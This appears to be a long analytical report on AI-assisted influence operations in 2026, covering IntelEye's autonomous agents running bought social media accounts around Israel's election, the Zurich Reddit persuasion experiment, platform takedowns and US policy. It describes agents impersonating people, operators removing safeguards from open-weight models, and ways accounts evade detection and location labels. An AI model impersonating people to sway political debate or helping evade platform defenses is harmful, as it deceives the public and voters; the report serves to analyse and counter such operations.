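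The follower totals are also easy to misread. Meta counted accounts that followed "one or more" of a network's accounts, so an account that followed five of them counts once. JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* described these accounts as "more than 79,000 people", but one person can have several accounts, and a follower can be a bot. Meta also didn't say how many of the followers were in the United States. An audience of meme fans in other countries would matter much less to an operation that wanted to influence American politics.

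Follower counts don't show how many people saw an account's posts, because followers may rarely see them and people who don't follow the account may see them too. Those non-followers are especially important for comment networks, since hundreds of people may read a child account's comment in a busy local Group without appearing in its follower count. Views, shares and replies from genuine users would be more informative. For the Iranian network, the only public information of this kind is the spokesperson's description, "meaningful but limited".

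### Whether this was the Times's second Israeli campaign

BlackCore is the closest public match for the company behind the Israeli network Meta disclosed. Viginum, the French government's service for detecting foreign disinformation, suspects the firm of interfering in France's local elections in March. Viginum also suspects it of meddling in elections in New York City and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick, *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). These places are in five of the eight countries on Meta's list, and the other three are Australia, Iran and Gabon.

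The French details fit as well. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of election interference in NYC, Scotland* reports that French authorities suspected BlackCore of an online smear campaign against three candidates from the hard-left party France Unbowed. The network Meta disclosed had created brands to attack candidates in the same elections. So much overlap makes BlackCore a reasonable suspect, but Viginum's finding is itself a suspicion, and two firms could have worked in the same countries, perhaps even for the same clients.

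The link to the Times article is weaker. The evidence for it is that Meta's network was Israeli, commercial and automated, and was active on all four platforms the Times named. The Times also mentioned that Meta had found an Israeli campaign, so its reporters evidently thought the finding was relevant. But the retellings of the article name only IntelEye and give no target for the second company that could be compared with Meta's list of countries.

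The network's use of an AI platform's API doesn't rule out a link, because DeepSeek offers its models through an API as well as for download.

IntelEye is a possible but poor match for Meta's network. Its co-founder said that about 1,000 of its accounts worked and that they left comments to boost engagement, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta's network was similar in that it had 1,044 Instagram accounts and used comments. But it was not aimed at Israel, and it was active before the French vote in March, months before IntelEye's summer campaign. The public evidence is not enough to establish that the network Meta removed was the second Israeli campaign reported by the Times, or which company ran it.

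### The missing Chinese network

Of the nine networks in the case studies, three came from Russia, three from Iran and one from Israel. Another was run from France and Spain, and the last from Ukraine and Bulgaria. None came from China, and there is no published takedown to compare with the Chinese campaign in the Times article. In the chapter on surveillance, however, Meta reports action against two Chinese companies that specialise in intercepting network traffic.

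Meta may have missed the campaign, or found it too late for a report that mainly covers the first half of the year. It may also have removed the accounts without publishing a case study, perhaps treating a small cluster as ordinary fake accounts. Meta refers to the networks it "disrupted and shared in this report", so it may have disrupted others that it did not share.

The campaign may have been very small. According to Al Bayan's summary, US officials said China had "tested" the same methods, which suggests a trial more than a full operation. Meta might not have thought a trial with a few dozen accounts and hardly any followers was worth a case study, especially if most of it was on X or TikTok.

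## IntelEye and the claim of defensive research

Of the operators behind the four campaigns in the Times article, only IntelEye responded publicly. Co-founder Maor Sellek confirmed that AI agents had run the company's accounts but called the work defensive research. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the accounts' purpose, which is harder to verify than their existence.

### How many accounts, and what they did

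The Times's sources, including a US security official, described a campaign with thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts but that only about 1,000 were operational. Both versions can be right if the official counted all the accounts IntelEye had acquired. Adelson wrote that the agents took over a thousand accounts, which sounds like hacking, but Sellek said the company had paid for them.

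It isn't clear why nine in ten of the accounts didn't work. Sellers sometimes deliver accounts that a platform has already disabled. The platforms may also have locked accounts after logins from an unfamiliar device, or the agents may have failed at a routine step such as entering a code from a text message. If the platforms locked the 9,000 accounts, their checks worked well, but the failure rate isn't evidence about those checks if the seller delivered dead accounts.

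Sellek said the agents weren't very successful at boosting engagement with their comments. That is plausible, since the Times's sources called the campaigns crude, but Sellek also had a reason to play down their effect. There is no public count of the comments or the people who saw them.

### Meta's removal of the accounts

Meta said it had detected most of IntelEye's accounts and taken them down, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts*, a summary published on 19 September. In the summary's paraphrase, Meta described the operation as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms. The summary doesn't say when Meta removed the accounts or how many it removed. "Most" could refer to the 10,000 accounts IntelEye bought, the 1,000 that worked, or only those on Facebook and Instagram.

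Without the date Meta found the accounts, it is hard to tell who deserves the credit. If Meta found them in July without help, its systems caught agents posing as people. If it found them in September because reporters had asked about IntelEye, the credit belongs to the Times and its sources. The word "detected" suggests that Meta found them itself, but it doesn't rule out a tip. Meta's August threat report would probably not have covered a summer operation, so the next one may give more detail.

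Meta and Sellek also differ on where the accounts came from. Meta said IntelEye created them, while Sellek said it bought them. Meta may have used "create" loosely, or it may have found that IntelEye registered some accounts itself.

The removal doesn't show whether the work was research, because a network can break Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior even if its operators run it for research. Instagram's terms have also long banned buying accounts.

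Meta can ban a company as well as remove its accounts. In May 2019 it banned Archimedes Group, a Tel Aviv consulting firm, from its platforms for deceptive activity aimed mostly at African countries. The firm had spent about $800,000 on advertising and its pages had 2.8 million followers, Israel Hayom (2019) reported. Meta is not known to have banned IntelEye. Neither TikTok nor X has announced that it removed any of IntelEye's accounts, although the Times's sources said the campaign ran on both.

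### Evidence for and against the research claim

Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had used DeepSeek to study how people could abuse poorly safeguarded models and to get better at detecting such abuse. Some of the known facts fit this explanation. The agents posted both for and against Netanyahu, while a paying client would normally want to help one side, and no client has come to light. DeepSeek was also a sensible model to test, because its developer can't switch off a copy that someone has downloaded.

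These facts are weak evidence, however. Operators also post on both sides when they want to inflame an argument or make their accounts look like a varied crowd. DeepSeek's models would suit a real campaign for the same reason they suit a test. Sellek's openness about the 10,000 accounts is some evidence for the claim, but the Times already had three sources on the campaign, so a flat denial would have been risky.

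The bigger problem with the claim about improving detection is that IntelEye didn't tell the platforms about the testing, which Sellek acknowledged it should have done. Platforms rarely know for certain which accounts an agent is running, so a list of 1,000 confirmed examples would have been very useful to them. They could have compared the accounts' logins and timing with those of genuine users. IntelEye could still have given them the list and its records afterwards, but there is no public sign that it did.

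IntelEye's earlier work fits either version. The company monitors the "dark web", a part of the internet that people can reach only with software that hides their location. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, wrote that IntelEye also did "direct, offensive intelligence work" and had reportedly gathered information at the Israeli government's request. Such a firm has good reason to study fake accounts, and it may also have a use for them, since investigators often need false identities to enter closed forums.

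IntelEye had also given conflicting accounts of its ownership. An Israeli newspaper reported that one co-founder had named Shalev Hulio, the former chief executive of NSO Group, as an investor. Another IntelEye official then told Gee that Hulio was not a shareholder but refused to clarify. These conflicting accounts are a reason to check the company's claims against documents, but they aren't evidence of an influence campaign.

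IntelEye may also have been developing a product. Showing that agents can run 1,000 accounts could help sell either a detection service or the agents themselves. In that case, the work might have been a genuine test but not a purely defensive one. This is speculation, but it would explain why a company might measure whether comments boosted engagement even if it had no client who cared about the election.

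Documents written before the test would be the best evidence of whether it was defensive research, as IntelEye claims. A research plan would normally state a question, a way to measure the answer, a limit on the number of comments and an end date. A contract that mentioned a candidate or a political message would be evidence against that claim. If IntelEye has such a plan, publishing it would support the claim far more than another denial.

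### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In a closely related case, where the research purpose was not in doubt, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

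The researchers had a language model write replies to people's posts. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. One account posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. The researchers reported in draft results that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

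The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told members in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify this and that people who knew about the test would not have reacted naturally. Sellek's defense also appeals to the value of learning how others could misuse a model.

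Reddit rejected the argument. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands of the university and the researchers. Before the experiment, a university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

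In some ways the Zurich team was more careful than IntelEye seems to have been. An ethics committee had reviewed the project, the researchers said a person checked every comment before it was posted, and they eventually disclosed the experiment to the moderators. Sellek said IntelEye gave autonomous agents control of its accounts. IntelEye's test may also have been larger, since two comments from each working account would have exceeded the Zurich total. However, there is no evidence that IntelEye's agents profiled individual users or invented traumatic experiences.

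The Reddit case also supports part of IntelEye's argument. Reddit had caught many of the researchers' accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment, but had missed others. That information about a platform's defenses is useful and would have been hard to get without using the platform.

### How to test agents without an election audience

IntelEye could have learned most of what Sellek said it wanted to know without involving the public. To find out whether DeepSeek would help with an influence campaign, the company could have asked it to invent voters, write misleading comments and plan when to post them, then counted how often it refused.

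Researchers can also test persuasion in private. Before the Zurich experiment became public, OpenAI had collected posts from the same Reddit forum, used its models to write replies and paid evaluators to compare them with human replies. The models' replies were never posted on Reddit. To study engagement, a researcher could show volunteers a copy of a social media feed, with agents commenting in some versions and not in others, and tell them afterwards which comments were fake. The results would be less realistic, because volunteers may behave differently from people using social media normally, but the researchers would know what each volunteer had seen.

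Testing whether agents can operate an app requires a more realistic setting. In 2020, Facebook engineers described one called WW, a simulation in which bots imitated scammers and their targets. The bots ran on Facebook's real code but were kept apart from real users. IntelEye couldn't have used WW without Meta's help, but it could have built a simple mock social network, which would have shown whether the agents could fill in forms, choose posts and reply to each other.

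Testing whether a platform would catch the agents is harder, because a copy doesn't include the platform's secret detection systems. When companies hire people to attack their own computer systems, they normally tell a few managers, who can stop the exercise, but not the staff who defend the systems, so that those staff aren't watching for the attack. IntelEye could have proposed the same arrangement to Meta, TikTok and X. If they had refused, it would have had to give up this part of the test or knowingly break their rules.

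Even a test on a live platform can avoid politics. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia have bought fake likes and comments to see whether platforms would remove them. They used apolitical posts, some of them old, to limit the effect on real discussions. Much of the fake engagement was still there weeks later. IntelEye could have had its agents comment on its own posts about cooking. The agents would have needed the same logins and much the same behavior, although comments about an election might attract more reports from users.

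Consent is difficult on a public platform because anyone can read a comment. A researcher can write to the people who replied to an agent and explain what happened, but not to everyone who only read the exchange. This is a good reason to keep such tests small and delete the comments quickly, though some effects would still be outside the researcher's control. Israeli media reported planted material as genuine news in nearly one in five identified disinformation campaigns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns*.

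Posting for both sides doesn't solve this problem either, because the effects may not cancel out. Before the election, an account under the name "Daniel Omer" posted a picture of Netanyahu and his wife with a caption wishing them the fate of the Ceausescus, the Romanian ruling couple whom soldiers shot in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters circulated the post as evidence of incitement against him. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fictitious accounts, linked the account to an Iranian influence operation.

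The contest was also close, with Netanyahu's bloc and the opposition virtually tied in polls two days before the vote, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report. There is no evidence that IntelEye's comments changed any votes. But the company couldn't have known in advance that they wouldn't, and it could have avoided the risk by choosing another subject.

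### The response of Israeli authorities

Israeli police had warned the country's technology companies about this kind of activity nearly four weeks before the Times article. Boaz Balat, head of the police investigations branch, sent them a letter about bots, fictitious accounts and false information that could create an artificial appearance of support. Turgeman and Wolman (2026) reported in *Bots, Fakes and Influence on the Elections*, published by ynet on 23 August, that Balat warned companies they could face legal liability if they ignored a genuine suspicion. It isn't publicly known whether IntelEye received the letter, or whether its agents were still posting by then.

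No Israeli authority is known to have investigated IntelEye or acted against it since. In June, Israel's state comptroller found that the country had no national policy on foreign influence operations and no authority in charge of them, The Jerusalem Post reported. Even an authority set up to stop foreign interference might not have had the power to act, because IntelEye is an Israeli company that was posting about an Israeli election.

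Domestic cases are more naturally a matter for the police, whose "Matzpen" department was working against influence operations inside Israel in the weeks before the vote. IntelEye's would not have been the only suspected domestic operation. Haaretz reported that dozens of bots originally created to undermine the Iranian government were now supporting Netanyahu's party, Likud. Trabelsi (2026) reported in Hebrew for the business newspaper Globes that TikTok, Meta and Google had also tightened their enforcement and worked with the Central Elections Committee. On 26 October, the day before the election, Turgeman (2026) reported in *Bots and Fake Messages* that the police were advising the public to be sceptical of any content in circulation.

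## What TikTok, X and the AI developers did

Meta could act only on Facebook and Instagram, but the Times's sources said the agents had also opened accounts on TikTok and X, which those companies had to find themselves. AI developers could also help when operators relied on a hosted model, because closing an operator's account cuts off access to the model.

### TikTok's reports

Until 2024, TikTok summarised the influence campaigns it had removed in a broad quarterly report. In May 2024, it announced a separate report for these campaigns in *Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts* (2024). A spokesperson said takedown reports could also come out closer to the time of removal, according to The Boston Globe (2024). Meta's threat reports sometimes come out months after a removal.

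TikTok's term "covert influence operation" means much the same as Meta's "coordinated inauthentic behavior". For each network, TikTok reports the country, the number of accounts, their followers and the operators' methods. The Russian trade site SecurityLab complained in *A Million Banned Bots a Day* (2026) that these reports make it hard to tell how many people saw the posts or how long a network went unnoticed.

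One of SecurityLab's examples is a network from Kazakhstan that had six accounts but almost 493,000 followers, about six times as many as the Iranian network that Meta removed. The operators posted criticism of US foreign policy on pages that were already popular, so many of the followers had presumably followed them for other content.

According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, TikTok and Meta both reported this year that people were using AI to create accounts and content on their platforms, which is a weaker claim than the one about agents. No TikTok takedown is publicly linked to any of the four campaigns, and TikTok has made no known statement about them. It did remove accounts that impersonated Israeli candidates and officials, but IntelEye's agents aren't known to have impersonated either, so the removals aren't evidence that TikTok caught those agents.

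TikTok also reported removing more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day. Even if all 10,000 accounts IntelEye bought had been on TikTok, they would equal only about 0.01% of that total. SecurityLab points out that TikTok calls the removed accounts fake, not automated, and that people may run many of them.

The joint venture that took over TikTok's American operations in January issues its own quarterly figures. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the venture removed 14.6 million fake accounts and 781.4 million fake followers between April and June, and blocked the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts. These numbers were well above the previous quarter's, which Hutchinson thought could mean either more spam or better detection.

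In July, before the Times article appeared, TikTok said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). This could help against accounts that mass-produce AI-made videos, but it might do little against an agent that mostly leaves short comments. It could also wrongly flag genuine users who make their videos with AI.

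On 5 October, TikTok's US venture said it would increase its monitoring of coordinated influence operations and misleading AI content before the midterms. It also planned an election "Mission Control Center" to coordinate investigations and extra protection for elected officials' accounts. Hutchinson (2026) described the election period as a key test of TikTok's new American ownership in *TikTok outlines US election preparations*. The announcement came 17 days after the Times article, but TikTok would have needed an election plan anyway.

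### X and the Chinese bot farm

Meta's August report, published on 27 August, contained no Chinese influence network, but on the same day X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said around 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had removed the bot farm.

The 200 accounts claimed that AI data centers were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. Some posted AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. X said the accounts had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", which describes a possible effect rather than a measured one. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) pointed out that many Americans already held these views and that electricity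 prices were rising. As with Meta's rule, the accounts could be fake even if their posts were true.

X did not say what the other 199,800 or so accounts were doing. They may have been spam, amplifiers or accounts kept in reserve. The size of the operation depends on the answer, because 200 accounts posting about data centers is a small campaign, while 200,000 accounts pushing political messages would be one of the largest ever found. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) led with the data centers, so a reader could easily think all the accounts were involved.

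At least two of the images that X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which described a Chinese campaign that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts behind the campaign. X may have used the published images to find the accounts on its platform, or found them independently. Either the operators' posts were still on X after OpenAI had identified the campaign, or X took more than two months to announce their removal.

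The bot farm could be the Chinese campaign in the Times article. Both were Chinese operations on X that used AI, and X announced its finding three weeks before the article. But the operators of the data center campaign had used ChatGPT, while the Times's sources described agents built on Chinese open-weight models. Operators can use both kinds of model, though. X also didn't say that agents ran the accounts, and the Times didn't say what the Chinese campaign posted about, so there is little to compare.

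X has a much bigger problem with accounts that operators registered in advance. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said in January that the Chinese government flooded the site's search results with pornography during political unrest so that people in China couldn't find news. According to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026), Bier said the government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts created before X tightened its sign-up process. If that estimate is right and the 200,000 bot accounts came from the pool, X removed 2% to 4% of it.

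Twitter, as X was called until 2023, used to be more specific. In August 2019 it identified 936 Chinese accounts that targeted the protests in Hong Kong and said it had reliable evidence that the state was behind them. It also suspended about 200,000 accounts from a larger, spam-heavy network around them. In 2020 it described another operation as 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified their posts. A similar breakdown of the 2026 bot farm would let outsiders tell whether the 200 data center accounts were its core or a sideline.

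X is not known to have issued a regular report on influence operations in 2026 or to have responded publicly to the Times article. NATO StratCom COE, the alliance's communications research centre in Latvia, compared the major platforms and found that only TikTok had published detailed information on covert influence operations during the period it studied. X could have removed accounts from the four campaigns without announcing it.

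### What location labels reveal

X and Instagram also show some information about where an account is based, so users can check an account without waiting for the platform to investigate it.

"Ervin B. Hoskins" claimed to be an American freelance writer but was one of the fake journalists in an Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October. Account information on X showed that he had connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's showed that his account there was based in Iran. OpenAI provided screenshots of both, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. Both accounts appeared to be suspended by the time of the report.

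The operators had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, but the labels still showed the correct region. X's label seems to refer to the regional version of the app, which could explain why a VPN alone wouldn't hide the region. Or the operators may have been careless when they used social media.

A location label is only a clue to who runs an account. An American freelancer could live in Iraq or have bought a phone there, and X's wording covers a whole region. The labels also don't show whether a person or an agent is using the account. More careful operators could get around them by buying American accounts or working through devices in the United States. The Iranian network that Meta removed in August connected only through American and Canadian proxy or hosting services, so a label based on the internet connection would probably have been wrong.

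### How the platforms' disclosures compare

| | Meta | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it discloses | Case studies with accounts, followers, targets, methods and ad spending | Country, accounts, followers and methods for each network; overall totals of fake accounts | In August 2026, a total, a suspected country and sample posts |
| How often | Twice a year | Separate series on influence operations since 2024; quarterly totals for the US | One known statement in 2026 |
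| Names the operator? | Sometimes; more often only a country | Gives the country | Only "suspected Chinese" |
| Shares threat indicators? | Yes, publicly on GitHub | None known | None known |

The last row covers only public sharing. The companies may also exchange account names and domains privately. Publishing these details helps smaller platforms and independent researchers, who may not be part of those exchanges, search for the same operation.

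Meta's reports are the easiest to check, but that doesn't necessarily mean Meta is better at detecting fake-account networks. A company could publish excellent case studies of the few networks it catches and miss many others.

### Stopping an operation at the model

A company that hosts its own model can see what operators ask the model to do, as in the Burke Institute case. OpenAI's investigators might see a request for fifty comments written as if by Americans before any of the comments appear online. They can also see drafts that the operator never posts.

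This access sometimes helps with attribution. In September, Anthropic reported that a China-based actor had used Claude to develop software for suppressing air defenses. According to Baptista and Vicens (2026), in *Factbox-How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*, account information linked the actor to Chinese research institutions, including a military academy, and Anthropic banned the accounts. A company could use the same kind of evidence to attribute an influence operation, though this case wasn't one.

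A developer can close the operators' accounts and share its findings with the platforms, but it can't delete posts from Instagram or X. In 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that had written comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. Meta then used OpenAI's information to confirm that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). The Burke Institute tip in August 2026 worked the same way.

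### "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October, described an Iranian operation that it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long English-language articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

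The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Most were about the war, and some were about American domestic politics. The comments blamed the United States for the aggression, questioned whether Israel was a reliable ally and presented Iran as the victim, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

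This part of the operation resembles the four campaigns in the Times article, but there is no sign that it used agents. The operators could have pasted the comments in by hand or used a script to post them.

OpenAI found that the comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). OpenAI rated the commenting a 2 on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6. In an earlier Iranian case, OpenAI had described Category 2 as activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked up the content or shared it widely.

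The articles got a 4 because real publications had run them. One of these outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, according to The Jerusalem Post, but nobody has published how many people read the articles.

One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff don't review posts before they appear. NPR reported this detail, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) noted it. A post in that section is weaker evidence of success than an article that an editor accepted.

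The difference between the two scores fits a wider pattern. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. If that holds generally, replacing a few human commenters with hundreds of agents may not help an operator much. But OpenAI only sees operations that use its models, and its sample excludes any that succeeded without being noticed.

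OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. It thought the operation looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the firm. The Iranian location is therefore not enough to show that Iran's government ran the operation.

It is unclear how much the ban disrupted the campaign. The articles had been appearing for about 15 months, and the latest came out in the same month as OpenAI's report. OpenAI's follower figures date from August, so it was probably investigating by then. It may have delayed the ban while it gathered evidence, or the operators may have kept publishing after they lost access. Articles already sent to editors could also have come out after the ban.

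The same report described "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America, which shows how much a developer can learn about an operation that uses its hosted model. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. In one, they claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake email from an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against accepting their claims without checking them. It rated the operation a 5, its highest rating so far.

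### Open-weight models and the Chinese developers

When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, the developer receives none of this evidence and has no customer account to close. The developer can take the model off its website or release a safer version, but existing copies will keep working.

Whether anyone can intervene depends on where the model runs. Many companies offer open-weight models as a hosted service, and DeepSeek does this with its own. The company running the service may be able to identify an operator's account and ban it. If the operator instead installs the model on a rented server, the server's owner can cut them off, but it would normally need a tip because it has no particular reason to read what a customer's software is writing.

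The Times's sources said the operators had used downloadable models and in most cases had switched off the safeguards. This suggests that they ran the models privately, since users of a hosted service usually can't change the model's training. It isn't proof, because a hosted model can also have weak safeguards, or a user may get around them with prompts.

Closing accounts at one company can also push operators towards another model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an actor it had banned the year before was linked to an influence operation that Anthropic later disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. A ban still slows operators down and may leave them with a worse model, but these setbacks shrink as open-weight models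 improve.

Neither DeepSeek nor any other Chinese developer is known to have responded to the Times article. DeepSeek is the only developer publicly connected with one of the four campaigns, because IntelEye admitted using its model. Secondhand accounts of the article don't identify the models behind the other three.

If IntelEye used DeepSeek's hosted service for any of its work, DeepSeek could look for the account and review the prompts the agents had sent. DeepSeek would have no record of prompts sent to downloaded copies of its model. It could try to make the safeguards in its next model harder to remove, but IntelEye could keep using the old one.

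## What US officials said and what they could do

The only US officials known to have discussed the four campaigns are the Times's unnamed sources, who worried most about the Iranian one and feared similar efforts before the midterms. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, a US security official said that IntelEye's activities came to the attention of US intelligence and social media companies "earlier this year", which suggests that the government had known about at least one campaign for a while. The official didn't say who noticed first, or whether the government and the companies told each other.

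### Named statements after the article

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, is not known to have commented on the campaigns. The same is true of the FBI, the State Department, the White House and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections. Several named officials and lawmakers talked about foreign influence or election security in the following weeks, but only in general terms.

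On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defense (DiMolfetta, 2026). The order came ten days after the Times article but probably originated earlier. US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency normally run a joint Election Security Group in election years. That spring, their new head, General Joshua Rudd, told senators, "I don't know that an ESG has been established yet", CNN reported. By May, the two organisations expected to bring the group back and were preparing proposals for Hegseth.

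Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Drozdiak for an article published on 15 October that AI could help foreign actors plan operations and choose audiences. He called this "a significant evolution in the threat". White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis told Drozdiak that the administration was prosecuting election crimes, securing election infrastructure and protecting voters from fraud and coercion. None of these measures deals directly with foreign fake accounts. On 21 October, Bis told NPR that Trump had done more than any other president for free and fair elections (*Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim*, 2026).

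The same day, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described a classified assessment that Congress had just received. Himes said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were all trying to influence voters, but that nothing suggested any country had the ability or intention to interfere with voting. He described a "pretty robust influence environment" (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Officials use "influence" for attempts to change what voters think and "interference" for attempts to tamper with the voting itself. They can therefore accurately say that nobody interfered in an election even if thousands of foreign fake accounts tried to influence voters.

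No Republican in Congress is known to have commented on the agents either. But in May, Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, had said that foreign adversaries could have "significant influence" on races in a single state or congressional district. His statement is a reason to take small influence campaigns seriously, but it isn't evidence that the Iranian one affected a race.

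### The offices that handled foreign influence

Four parts of the federal government used to do most of this work. The administration closed or reduced all of them in 2025.

| Body | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and shared information with state officials and social media companies | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
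| CISA's election work | Helped states secure their elections and, for a time, tracked false claims about voting | CISA stopped its disinformation work in early 2025 and later cut back its help to states |
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Exposed and countered foreign propaganda, mainly abroad | Its legal authority expired in December 2024; Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025 |
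| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined the spy agencies' intelligence on foreign influence | Intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard scaled it back in 2025 and moved its work to other offices |

The first Trump administration had created the FBI task force after Russia tried to influence the 2016 election, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Before the cuts, ODNI's *Election Security* page described the newer Foreign Malign Influence Center as the government's main organisation for putting together intelligence on foreign influence. ODNI's definition of foreign influence covered private groups as well as governments, but only when they tried to affect "another nation's" politics. It probably would not have covered IntelEye, an Israeli company posting about an Israeli election.

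Suppose an American spy agency obtained a list of Instagram usernames from a computer in Tehran. Under the old arrangement, analysts at the center could have compared the list with what other agencies knew. After the agencies agreed on a version without secret details, the FBI task force could have given it to Meta. If the accounts were spreading a false closing time for polling stations, CISA could have alerted local election officials. Some of these people still work in other government offices, and the FBI can still call Meta. But a company or a county clerk may no longer know whom to call, and a warning can get stuck between offices.

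### The dispute over censorship

The administration argued that this work had led to censorship of Americans. Bondi disbanded the task force with the stated aims of freeing resources for more pressing priorities and ending the risk of "further weaponization". Rubio accused the State Department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. Republicans argued that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's efforts against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservatives' free speech, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.

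The argument is strongest against CISA's practice in 2020 of forwarding to platforms posts that state and local officials had reported as false. Americans had written many of these posts. The platforms made their own decisions about them, but a citizen could reasonably object to a federal agency passing on complaints about lawful speech. CISA had ended the practice by the 2022 midterms, well before the cuts. The argument is much weaker against a tip that someone in Iran is running an account that claims to belong to a student in San Diego, provided the tip is right.

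Critics say that without these offices, warnings will be missed or arrive too late. The Brennan Center wrote that moving the center's duties to several offices had fragmented them, and noted that the center had uncovered an Iranian effort against Trump. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, told Drozdiak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, urged Congress to make the administration specify which agencies would watch each threat and who would coordinate their analysis.

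Meta found the Iranian network through an internal investigation, and nobody has identified an American warning that failed to reach the company, so the network is not a clear example of this harm. The cuts may have mattered more on X and TikTok, but there is no public evidence either way.

### The position by late 2026

In May, two officials took over coordinating intelligence on election threats. Dave Mastro came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the spy agencies' joint assessments, and James Cangialosi from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. It had been unclear for months whether anyone had that job, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). Olivia Coleman, a spokesperson for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), said the office was giving Congress "robust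 briefings, on par with" those of earlier election years.

Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee disagreed. In a letter of 2 July to William Pulte, who had become acting intelligence director after Gabbard, they complained that the committee had received a single briefing on the midterms, for staff only (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026). They also wrote that the intelligence agencies had broken the law by failing to deliver a report on threats to the election by 7 May, 180 days before the vote.

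Warner and Himes acknowledged that access had improved by October under a new director, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Their account is fairly credible because both had been critical of the administration.

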